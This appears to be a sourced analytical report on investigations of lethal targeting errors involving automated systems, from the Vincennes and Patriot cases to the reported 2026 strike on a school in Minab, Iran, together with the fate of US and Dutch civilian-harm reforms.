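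## What have investigations found when automated systems contributed to the error?

In Uruzgan, people had the important facts and passed on a misleading version of them. In other cases, a computer holds the facts or is supposed to check them. Investigators then have to work out whether the computer was wrong or whether people misread it, trusted it too much or never looked at it. Official inquiries into two older systems answered that question fairly well. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry into the Minab school strike, so most of what the public knows about the strike's causes comes from unnamed officials.

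### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew, detected the plane soon after take-off. The crew had about seven minutes to identify it and decided it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

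Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation, had data tapes from the ship's computers showing that the aircraft had climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. But several crew members remembered it descending, and one had reported a military code. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort what their consoles displayed. He thought the military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because an operator had set the identification equipment to listen near the airport and hadn't moved it as the airliner flew on.

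In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) recalls that investigations at the time blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. But the large screens in the ship's control room didn't show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display and compare it with the next one. The computer's data were correct, but a frightened person could easily misread them in that form. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for better displays when he endorsed the report. Several witnesses agreed that the aircraft had descended, and Fogarty needed the tapes to show that it hadn't.

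### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air-defence system that classifies whatever its radar detects and can fire with very little human involvement. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had worked very poorly. The same problem had already appeared in many training exercises. The batteries also received too little information from other sensors to notice a mistake.

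The board also criticised how the army operated the system. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind, when a crew that hesitated might die. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose every flight passed one battery and the software mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate). It would then raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

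A general rule to believe the computer, or to doubt it, is not much use to a crew that doesn't know how often the system is wrong in that day's conditions. Studying only the Vincennes might suggest the first rule, and studying only Patriot the second.

### What happened in Minab

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives one of the fullest accounts of the attack. Associated Press (AP) reporters pieced the account together in July from satellite images, video and interviews. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in a former base building next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was one of more than 30 schools with that name, which served families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers on the base, and others came from the local Baluch minority.

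The site had looked like a school for years. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in March by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises an investigation Bloomberg published in September.

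On the morning of 28 February, teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9.40 and started phoning parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10.15. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard with her preschoolers at around 11.16 when the first missile hit the steps. The second struck less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room for protection, and that the second missile hit that area too. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry said there were three.

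AP found damage to at least five buildings in the compound, which fits the UN mission's conclusion that US forces had aimed at the school building itself rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. The strike was therefore a misidentification, though it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two kinds that Lewis and Ilachinski describe. Staff relied on an identification that had once been correct, and no crew saw schoolchildren and mistook them for soldiers.

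Reported death tolls have varied considerably. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175, while Iranian state media settled on 168. In April, after DNA tests, the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a six-month fetus. Airwars checked names against independent sources and, by October, had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. An older passage in the Airwars record still gives 152.

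The death toll is unclear partly because reports disagree about whom the figure of 168 covers. Some take it as the number of children and add 14 adults, whereas the prosecutor described it as the earlier total for everyone. Counting was also difficult because, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman, about 40 percent of the bodies could not at first be identified. The family of seven-year-old Makan Nasiri have recovered only a sweater and a shoe. The prosecutor's lower figure is fairly believable because it was inconvenient for his government. Iran's footballers still wore pins with the number 168 when they arrived at the World Cup, two months after he lowered the total.

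### What is on the record

The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility. As of June, it had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. President Trump at first blamed Iran, although video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran is not known to possess. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from a small and openly partisan outlet, quotes him as saying in June that "nobody did that on purpose". A little later he told reporters that he didn't think it was the United States. In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but suggested that images of missile fragments could be "AI generated". His statements are too inconsistent to count as an admission or a denial.

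American officials have confirmed that they used AI in the war, but not that it had anything to do with the school. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Wes Bryant, a former official who led civilian-harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list, which identifies places US forces must not attack, was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

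Anzalone (2026) recounts in *UN Report* that the UN mission found US forces had failed to verify the target properly, and called this "beyond mere negligence". For the cause, however, the mission cited civil society groups that considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on outside evidence and can't establish what anyone at Central Command saw on a screen.

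### What unnamed officials have said

Most of the detailed claims about the causes come from unnamed sources. Within two weeks of the strike, officials told the New York Times that Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated data, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database still listed the school as part of the base.

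Later reports explained how the error went uncorrected. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times article, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. An official gave AP a similar account and said the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school.

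Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence on possible targets in Iran. Then in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff cuts and overreliance on AI had also contributed to the error.

These sources may all be telling the truth and still have reasons to stress different things, since the intelligence agency, Central Command, the contractor and the defense secretary would each look better if the blame fell mainly on one of the others. The claim about old data is the best supported, because officials have given versions of it to several news organisations over many months. The claim about over-reliance on AI comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources. Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) have overstated what those sources said. The officials listed AI as one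 of several causes, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

### Was the database to blame?

The main cause may have been bad data. The central database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and some of the target data that US forces used in Syria in the 2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If bad data was the main cause, AI hardly matters, because an officer with a paper map and the same database entry would have chosen the same building.

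Some targeting experts conclude that the military needs more automation. A program could compare each target with Google Maps or a similar public service and send anything odd to a person. This might well have flagged the school, whose play area was visible on Google Earth.

But The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had had its own entrances for about three years, and its painted walls and football pitch were visible from space, so a clear picture should have shown a school to anyone looking for one. Perhaps the imagery was older, or someone confused its age with that of the analyst's note, which was also about seven years old. Otherwise, staff had a usable picture and either didn't examine it or didn't ask whether the building was still military. The Los Angeles Times found that staff had reviewed the building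 several times without correcting the entry. Bad data therefore better explains how the school got onto the list of possible targets than why it stayed there.

### Did people rely too much on AI?

The software at issue, the Maven Smart System, is made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence and helps staff build target lists. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site in Minab, but it didn't.

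If that is right, Maven could have contributed to the deaths without making an error itself, because staff may have skipped a check they thought the software was doing. The Patriot crews similarly trusted their system, but Patriot was supposed to identify aircraft and did it badly, while Maven may never have been meant to check the age and accuracy of intelligence.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for reasons to disqualify the target, and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers have missed.

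Erfan goes too far in treating this change as close to an admission, because a company can improve a product after an accident without having caused it, and it would be bad if companies were afraid to. But the change does suggest that such a check was feasible, and so that somebody could have asked for it earlier. Larry Lewis, whose studies of civilian harm supplied the categories above, told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask suppliers to build protections for civilians into AI tools, and so go without them. If he is right, Palantir's reply may be accurate without explaining why the military bought a fast targeting system that lacked this function.

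It is also unclear which AI models were involved. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's model Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the administration said it had used AI from Elon Musk's company for strikes on Iran. None of this shows that a model proposed the school as a target. The building had been in the database for years, so it could have reached the strike list through ordinary planning.

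Amodei's answer could be accurate, even if it sounds evasive. A company that supplies a model for classified work may have no access to the records of what people asked the model. In that case, only the military or its contractor can find out, and a promise by the developer to investigate would be worth little.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. This is sensible, but hard to apply to a case like Minab. The school's entry probably looked much like those for hundreds of real military buildings, and an analyst would have needed a reason to question that one.

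### Speed, staff and command

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds. Staff had presumably prepared many of them beforehand, so this isn't how long anyone spent on each. Officials told Bloomberg that an order for an extensive assault had left much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks mistakes were inevitable because people had so little time to review the intelligence. But the building had been on file for years, and nobody had corrected the entry when there was plenty of time. Haste in February therefore didn't create the error, though it could have prevented a last check.

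Others put more weight on the loss of staff whose job was to protect civilians. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry thought Hegseth's cuts had helped "set the stage", according to Raw Story's *Hegseth 'set the stage' for killing 123 kids* (2026).

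The Pentagon set up its civilian protection office in late 2022, when the school had been separate from the base for about six years. The office knew that the no-strike list was out of date but hadn't corrected the school's entry before the cuts, though it might have done so eventually. Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day, but they could have concentrated on buildings near homes and streets.

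Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme the system is named after, holds commanders responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Target vetting is an optional procedure for doing this. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it's unclear whether anyone ordered vetting.

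CNN's sources strengthen the case against the commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If a commander saw such a warning about this building and ignored it, poor databases and fast software would be much weaker excuses. But as with the Kunduz hospital, a finding that commanders should have checked doesn't explain why they didn't. Shanahan offers a partial explanation, saying that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

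CNN's and Bloomberg's sources seem to disagree about whether the software gave any warning. Both could be right, because a program can warn that a file is old without detecting what is wrong with it. An alert in one program may also never reach someone using another. If most of the files on Iran carried the same warning, commanders would have learned very little from it about this particular building. They would still have been responsible for choosing whether to delay a large part of the campaign or accept a risk they couldn't measure.

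### Why several causes can be true at once

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these causes combine. Suppose that 1 percent of the entries in a target database are really civilian buildings. A command strikes 200 targets, and its staff have time to catch 90 percent of the errors. They begin with two wrong entries and miss a tenth of them, so the expected number of mistaken strikes is 0.2. Now suppose that software lets the command strike 1,000 targets, but hurried staff catch only half of the errors:

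1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5

The expected number of mistaken strikes is 25 times as high, because the larger number of targets multiplies it by five and the weaker checking multiplies it by five again. The database is no worse than before. Which single cause someone blames for the five mistakes depends on what they take for granted. Halving the errors in the database would halve the expected number of mistaken strikes, and so would striking half as many targets. The software could also be an improvement if the command used the time it saved to check targets.

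This doesn't mean every proposed cause contributed to the error at Minab. Investigators could identify the actual causes from files that mostly exist already, if the military kept them.

| Possible cause | Records to examine | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The target file, its edit history and the dates of its images | Nobody working on the target had a recent image or access to the 2019 note | Someone had opened the note or attached a newer image |
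| Reliance on AI | Maven's activity logs, the prompts and outputs of any model, and staff instructions | Staff skipped a manual check because they expected Maven to do it | Staff chose the building without Maven and reviewed it by hand |
| Speed | The times at which staff proposed, reviewed and approved the target | The file went through in minutes during the last days of February | Staff finished a full review months earlier |
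| Staff cuts | The former team's past reviews and its plans for the no-strike list | The team used to check this kind of target and often removed schools | The team had reviewed this site and missed the school |
| Command failure | The alert log, any request for vetting and the order approving the strike | A commander saw a warning about this file and approved it anyway | The warning never reached anyone with authority to stop the strike |

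Like the tapes from the Vincennes, the logs can correct sincere but mistaken memories. People who took part in the planning may remember seeing no warning when one was displayed, or remember a review as careful when it lasted only 40 seconds. Interviews would still be necessary, because a log can show that an officer closed an alert but not what the officer thought it meant.

### Where the inquiry stands

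If the officials who spoke to reporters are right, the military concluded within a week that US forces had hit the school. A battle damage assessment normally has three stages, and Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that analysts had finished the first two by then. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, and CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

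A US official gave CNN a reasonable defence, saying that the internal inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was supposed to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another source said they could have. According to the official, the general's findings went to Central Command in April, and the delay since then came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved many layers.

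Some of CNN's sources suspected a different motive, that senior leaders didn't want another embarrassing review. This is plausible but unproven. A 2025 Defense Intelligence Agency assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" the programme. After the assessment leaked, Trump and Hegseth were angry, and the agency's director lost his job.

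While US forces were still attacking Iran, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Officers choosing the next targets could have used that information to avoid the same mistake, even if the public had to wait for the full report.

In May, Cooper called the inquiry complex and promised to publish its findings when it was finished. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report, ABC News reported in *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). More lawmakers demanded its release on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress hadn't received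 enough information. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the congressional elections on 3 November, although it had been almost complete for months.

The Navy published a censored version of Fogarty's report on the Vincennes less than seven weeks after the ship shot down the airliner. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and gave details in less than a month. On 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the attack on the school, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

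## Which reforms followed, and did they last?

By the time US forces hit the school in Minab, the Pentagon had lost most of the staff who were supposed to turn findings about civilian deaths into new procedures. They had worked for a programme that officials created after earlier mistakes, and previous reforms had faded too. These reforms usually began after a strike killed many people and outsiders showed that the official account was wrong, but they were hard to sustain once public attention moved on.

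### Afghanistan after 2008

In August 2008 a US air strike hit Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan. The UN reported about 90 civilian deaths. US forces at first acknowledged five to seven, then 33 after a mobile-phone video of the bodies emerged. That year the NATO-led command in Kabul set up its cell to track civilian casualties and issued a directive limiting force near civilians. After another strike killed dozens of villagers in May 2009, a new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, further restricted air strikes on houses. His rule of thumb, according to ProPublica, was that every innocent person killed created at least ten new enemies.

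The UN mission in Afghanistan published these counts of civilian deaths in its annual reports:

| Civilians killed | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Afghan government and international forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, in air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| By insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
| Total, including unattributed deaths | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |

Civilian deaths caused by the government side fell by almost half while the number of foreign troops more than doubled. Deaths from air strikes fell by more than two-thirds. Coalition aircraft released about 5,000 weapons in both 2008 and 2010, so less bombing doesn't explain the change. But Afghan civilians were not safer overall, because insurgents killed many more of them.

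The figures are good evidence that the coalition's use of air power changed, but weaker evidence that the directives caused the change. The UN began its most systematic recording only in 2009, so the 2008 figures may not be fully comparable. The coalition also gained surveillance aircraft and soldiers on the ground in those years, and either could have helped crews tell civilians from fighters. The best evidence that the directives helped is that, as CNA's analysts noticed, harm fell first around buildings and later in the open, each time after new guidance.

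Many soldiers complained that the rules put them in danger. American deaths in Afghanistan roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, but so did the number of American troops, many of whom went to the most violent provinces. Larry Lewis, who studied the question for the military, found no sign that the rules had increased coalition losses. A few soldiers could still have died because a pilot held back, since so few deaths wouldn't show up in the totals.

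Some evidence also suggests that restraint helped the coalition. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) compared violence in Afghan districts before and after coalition forces harmed civilians. It estimated that a typical incident, with two casualties, led to about six extra attacks in an average district over the next six weeks. The study had only 15 months of data, and although it tried to account for heavy fighting, which can cause both civilian casualties and later attacks, it may not have done so fully. It also measured the effect of killing civilians, not what troops lost by calling off strikes on real fighters.

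The restrictions depended on who was in command. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan, and in 2019 the UN counted 700 civilians killed from the air, about four times the 2010 figure. The Afghan air force, which had grown in the meantime, caused some of those deaths. The tracking cell belonged to the headquarters for the war in Afghanistan, so the coalition against the Islamic State had to build up its own procedures from 2014.

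### What Congress made compulsory

A president could also undo a predecessor's orders. In 2016 President Obama told the armed forces to consider information from all relevant sources when they reviewed civilian casualties. He also required an annual public count of deaths from strikes outside the main war zones. President Trump cancelled the public count in March 2019.

By then Congress had passed a separate law, which has required the Pentagon since 2018 to report every year on civilian casualties in its operations. That requirement has lasted. Under it, the department published the report in which it acknowledged 153 deaths in Yemen, even though the defence secretary at the time had little sympathy for the subject. But officials still decide whom to include. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the count left out everyone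 killed in the boat strikes.

Another law, passed in 2018, required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties. The department named the official within months and started drafting the policy in January 2020. Another disaster eventually pushed it to work faster, and it issued the policy in December 2023, more than five years after Congress had asked for one. The policy is the instruction that now governs American assessments.

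### The 2022 action plan

Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, ordered a review of civilian casualties after the heavy bombing of Raqqa and Mosul. Some advocacy groups found the review narrow, and the subject dropped out of the news. The Kabul drone strike followed in August 2021, and the *New York Times* published its investigations that autumn and winter. In January 2022 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, ordered a plan to address civilian harm, which the department released that August.

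According to the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), officials divided the plan's 11 objectives into 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Little in the plan was new; the Government Accountability Office found that it covered 61 of the 68 recommendations in nine earlier studies, the oldest from 2013. The military had known for years what its reviewers advised, but no one had been responsible for carrying out that advice across the whole department.

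The department hired staff to work on civilian harm. Estimates range from just over 150 people to almost 200, including about 40 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. The rest worked mainly inside the commands that plan and carry out operations. They mapped where civilians lived, assessed reports of harm, and in some places acted as a "red team" that argued against the assumptions behind a strike. The Daily Herald reported that they advised commanders but could not stop an attack.

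One of the more promising examples was the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most secret American raids and strikes. Its commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, had a three-person team on his staff, ordered detailed reviews of past strikes that had gone wrong, and changed procedures because of them. The command also developed its own training on cognitive bias and required it before deployment. This account comes partly from Wes Bryant, who worked with the command for the Center and was describing his own programme's success.

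The plan also included the database meant to replace the commands' spreadsheets. The Army had finished three of five test versions by early 2025 and expected people to start using it that October. The main text of the inspector general's report describes the database as on track, but an appendix says user testing had found it still unusable, with serious problems in how it handled data. The project ended when it later lost its funding, though it might have missed the October date anyway.

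There were other weaknesses before anyone cut anything. The committee of senior officials in charge of the plan met seven times in two years, and didn't settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Even then, some entries named only "combatant commands". Fourteen parts of the department told the inspector general that they had struggled to find and train suitable staff. (The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, disputed the criticism of the committee, but the inspector general says it supplied no new evidence.)

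The inspector general judged that officials had "mostly completed" seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025, or six according to the appendix. An action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished it or expected to by the deadline. An objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. The label is generous, since an objective could earn it with slightly more than a quarter of the work done or on schedule if every action involved the same number of organisations.

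All of this measures the programme's activity, not its results. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the department set goals and measure whether the plan was having an effect, but the department declined. Nobody knows how many deaths the programme prevented, so its supporters had little more than professional opinion to offer when a new defence secretary asked why he should keep it.

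### How the programme shrank without a decision

Pete Hegseth took office in January 2025 and soon asked the top commanders what to do with the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes the poll, which offered three choices: cut the staff by 65 percent, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine commanders picked the first, but it was the smallest cut available, so their votes don't show that they wanted a large one. The two in charge of nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three choices and asked to keep the whole programme.

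Central Command warned in a memo that losing its team would lead to more misidentified targets. The officers' support is some of the better evidence that the team's work was useful. Commanders naturally defend their own staff, but these officers had little to gain from extra scrutiny of their strikes.

In February 2025 the Army's leadership and the Pentagon's acting policy chief each proposed to abolish or drastically reduce the Center. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring it, and in June the department cut most of the money from its budget plans. Congress did not repeal the law. The inspector general found that as of April 2026 Hegseth hadn't formally announced a decision about the programme, but much of it had already stopped. The senior committee no longer met. The Army ended funding for the database and for its red-team instructors. One command had given up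 most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025, and an official at another didn't want to invest in a programme that might soon be unrecognisable.

By the end of 2025 the Center's staff had shrunk from 40 to seven civilians and two members of the military, according to its annual report, which The Intercept obtained before publication. Central Command's team fell to one person. Admiral Cooper said it had previously had ten, but Defense One gives 16, possibly because it counts posts, including unfilled ones. Central Command had said the team needed at least nine people to function. ProPublica reported in March that the command had brought back "a handful" of the positions for the war with Iran.

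The Department of War later posted the Center's annual report, which says the department "continued to operate" the Center throughout the year. That is correct, but readers could easily think it means little had changed.

### The department's reasons

Hegseth has said he wants to get rid of "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", and he regards much of this work as a restraint on soldiers who should concentrate on killing the enemy. The Army's acting secretary argued more specifically in February 2025 that the programme was redundant. Other critics have said that the laws of war and the normal targeting process already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

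The argument about redundancy has some merit, because military lawyers and targeting staff were already supposed to verify targets before the programme existed. But the same checks were in place at Kunduz and Kabul, and decision-makers there still didn't get the facts about civilians. A team dedicated to knowing where the hospitals and aid offices are doesn't obviously duplicate anyone's work. The Joint Staff also disagreed with the Army.

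By the time the inspector general asked, the department was relying mainly on a legal argument. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied in December 2025 that the department was complying with both laws because it had named the responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and said policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general answered that the laws also assign duties to the official and the Center, and left the recommendation open.

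At a House hearing in May 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, not from an attempt to scrap the work. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told him he was "in violation of the law right now", Army Times reported. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* likewise says the inspector general found violations. But the inspector general concluded only that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, because it lacks many of the people and tools it would need.

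In April 2026, after the Minab strike, Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of the original number. This was close to the option that nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Every regional command would get a team again, and the Center would move from the Army, which wanted to give it up, to the Joint Staff. NPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported at the end of August that Hegseth hadn't yet approved the plan. In September, a group of Western countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

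### The AI assistant

While it was losing staff, the Center built a prototype AI assistant to help military staff analyse the civilian surroundings of an operation more quickly. To build it, the Center gave Ask Sage, a generative AI platform the Army already used, access to its data on civilian harm. In an Army training exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent. Several other Army units have asked to use it.

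A 97 percent cut would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. That would be very useful to an office of nine people if the results are as good as before. But the figure measures only speed. To tell whether the assistant helps protect anyone, the Army would also need to know how many schools and clinics it missed, how often it invented one or put one in the wrong place, and how long staff spent checking its answers.

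Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst takes ten hours to map an area with 50 protected sites and misses two. The assistant takes 18 minutes and misses six. If the analyst then spends three hours checking the assistant's map against recent images and finds five of the six, the team saves almost seven hours and misses one site instead of two. If the team skips the check because the assistant is so fast, it misses six. The reported time saving would be 97 percent in both cases.

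An exercise is also an easier test than a war. The organisers usually know where everything is, whereas the American file on the Minab school was years out of date. An assistant that relied on that file would have repeated the mistake faster. A better test would give the assistant old records for a place that has since changed and check whether it detects the change.

Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) write in *From Promise to Peril* that the administration has replaced human analysts with AI assessments, but the AI assistant is a prototype that some units would like to try, and it hasn't replaced anybody yet. The staff cuts coincided with the prototype but began for other reasons. The word "assessments" can also mislead, because the assistant seems to help with planning, by describing where civilians are before an attack. Nothing suggests that it can carry out a civilian-harm assessment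 of a past strike.

### The Netherlands after Hawija

In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside went off and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. Later that month the defence minister told parliament she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes, although the US military had already judged the reports from Hawija credible. The public didn't learn that the Netherlands was responsible until October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed it.

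The government then appointed an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. In January 2025, almost ten years after the strike, it reported that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence and underestimated the danger to people living nearby. It also found that the ministry had made too little effort to learn what happened afterwards, and that ministers had given parliament incorrect or incomplete information. Less than two months later, the ministry found video of the strike that it had believed lost.

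The Dutch changes began before the commission finished. Thompson and her co-authors report that the defence ministry has worked on its policy with academics and civil society groups since 2021. The ministry has announced that it will give people ways to report harm, apologise directly to victims, and publish each assessment when it is complete, as well as an annual summary. Before joining another coalition, it also wants to agree with allies on a list of civilian-harm questions to discuss. This plan responds most directly to Hawija, where the Dutch carried out a strike without being able to check the information behind it.

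In 2026 the ministry disclosed that it had investigated a decade-old Dutch strike on a university building in Mosul and had apologised to the victims. That is a real change from 2015. But the American programme also looked healthy at the end of 2024, and the Netherlands has not yet had to apply its new rules during a large air campaign, when reports arrive faster than staff can read them and every admission may be politically damaging.

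### What kept a reform alive

| Reform | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on air strikes in Afghanistan | Commanders' orders | Later leaders loosened them |
| Public count of deaths outside war zones | A president's order | The next president cancelled it |
| Annual casualty report | Statute | Still published in 2026 |
| Department-wide policy | Statute | Still in force, with few people to carry it out |
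| Center of Excellence | Statute and the Army's budget | Still open, with nine staff |
| Teams inside commands | Department policy and yearly budgets | Mostly gone, perhaps returning in part |
| Common database | The Army's budget | Stopped before anyone could use it |
| Dutch reporting and publication | Ministry policy and work with outside groups | Still in place, untested in a major war |

Everything in the table that Congress required by statute still exists, but requiring an office by law doesn't guarantee that it can do its work. A stricter law could set a minimum number of staff, or require the department to show how many reports it has assessed and how long the assessments took. Officials would find it harder to satisfy such a law with an empty office, though they might hire people to meet the minimum and give them little to do.

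Funding is easier to cut than a legal duty. The Pentagon had estimated that it needed $72.8 million to fulfil the action plan. For 2026 it asked for cuts, but Congress still provided $11.6 million under the label "conflict operations analysis", according to information obtained by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. It is unclear whether the Pentagon spent the money on this work. The full programme had cost around $80 million a year, a tiny part of the defence budget, so saving money can't have been the main reason for cutting it.

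Unlike a central office, the teams inside commands gained defenders among the officers who used their advice. One defence official told ProPublica's reporters that without those commanders the programme would be "dead". Their support didn't protect the teams in 2025, but it helped bring about the proposal to restore them. Even if Hegseth approves it, rebuilding may be slow, because the department needed more than two years to hire the original staff and many of the people it trained have left.

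Published data gave outsiders official evidence to cite. Once the annual report had acknowledged the deaths in Yemen, for instance, nobody could dismiss all criticism of that campaign as propaganda. The Dutch government, which published no such data, was able to avoid responsibility for Hawija for four years. In both countries, though, reform depended on journalists, victims and legislators who kept asking questions.

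Such pressure can prompt a quick review, but not necessarily a thorough one. In May 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of almost 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and he said it hadn't. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on those reports, and that only the strike in Minab matched an American attack.

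## Is the military a good model for AI, compared with aviation and medicine?

The military's record of investigating civilian harm doesn't look like one an AI company's investigations team would want to copy. Central Command reviewed almost 40 reported strikes in a weekend, some witnesses were never interviewed, and some reforms didn't last. Aviation seems the obvious alternative, since airliners are far safer than they used to be.

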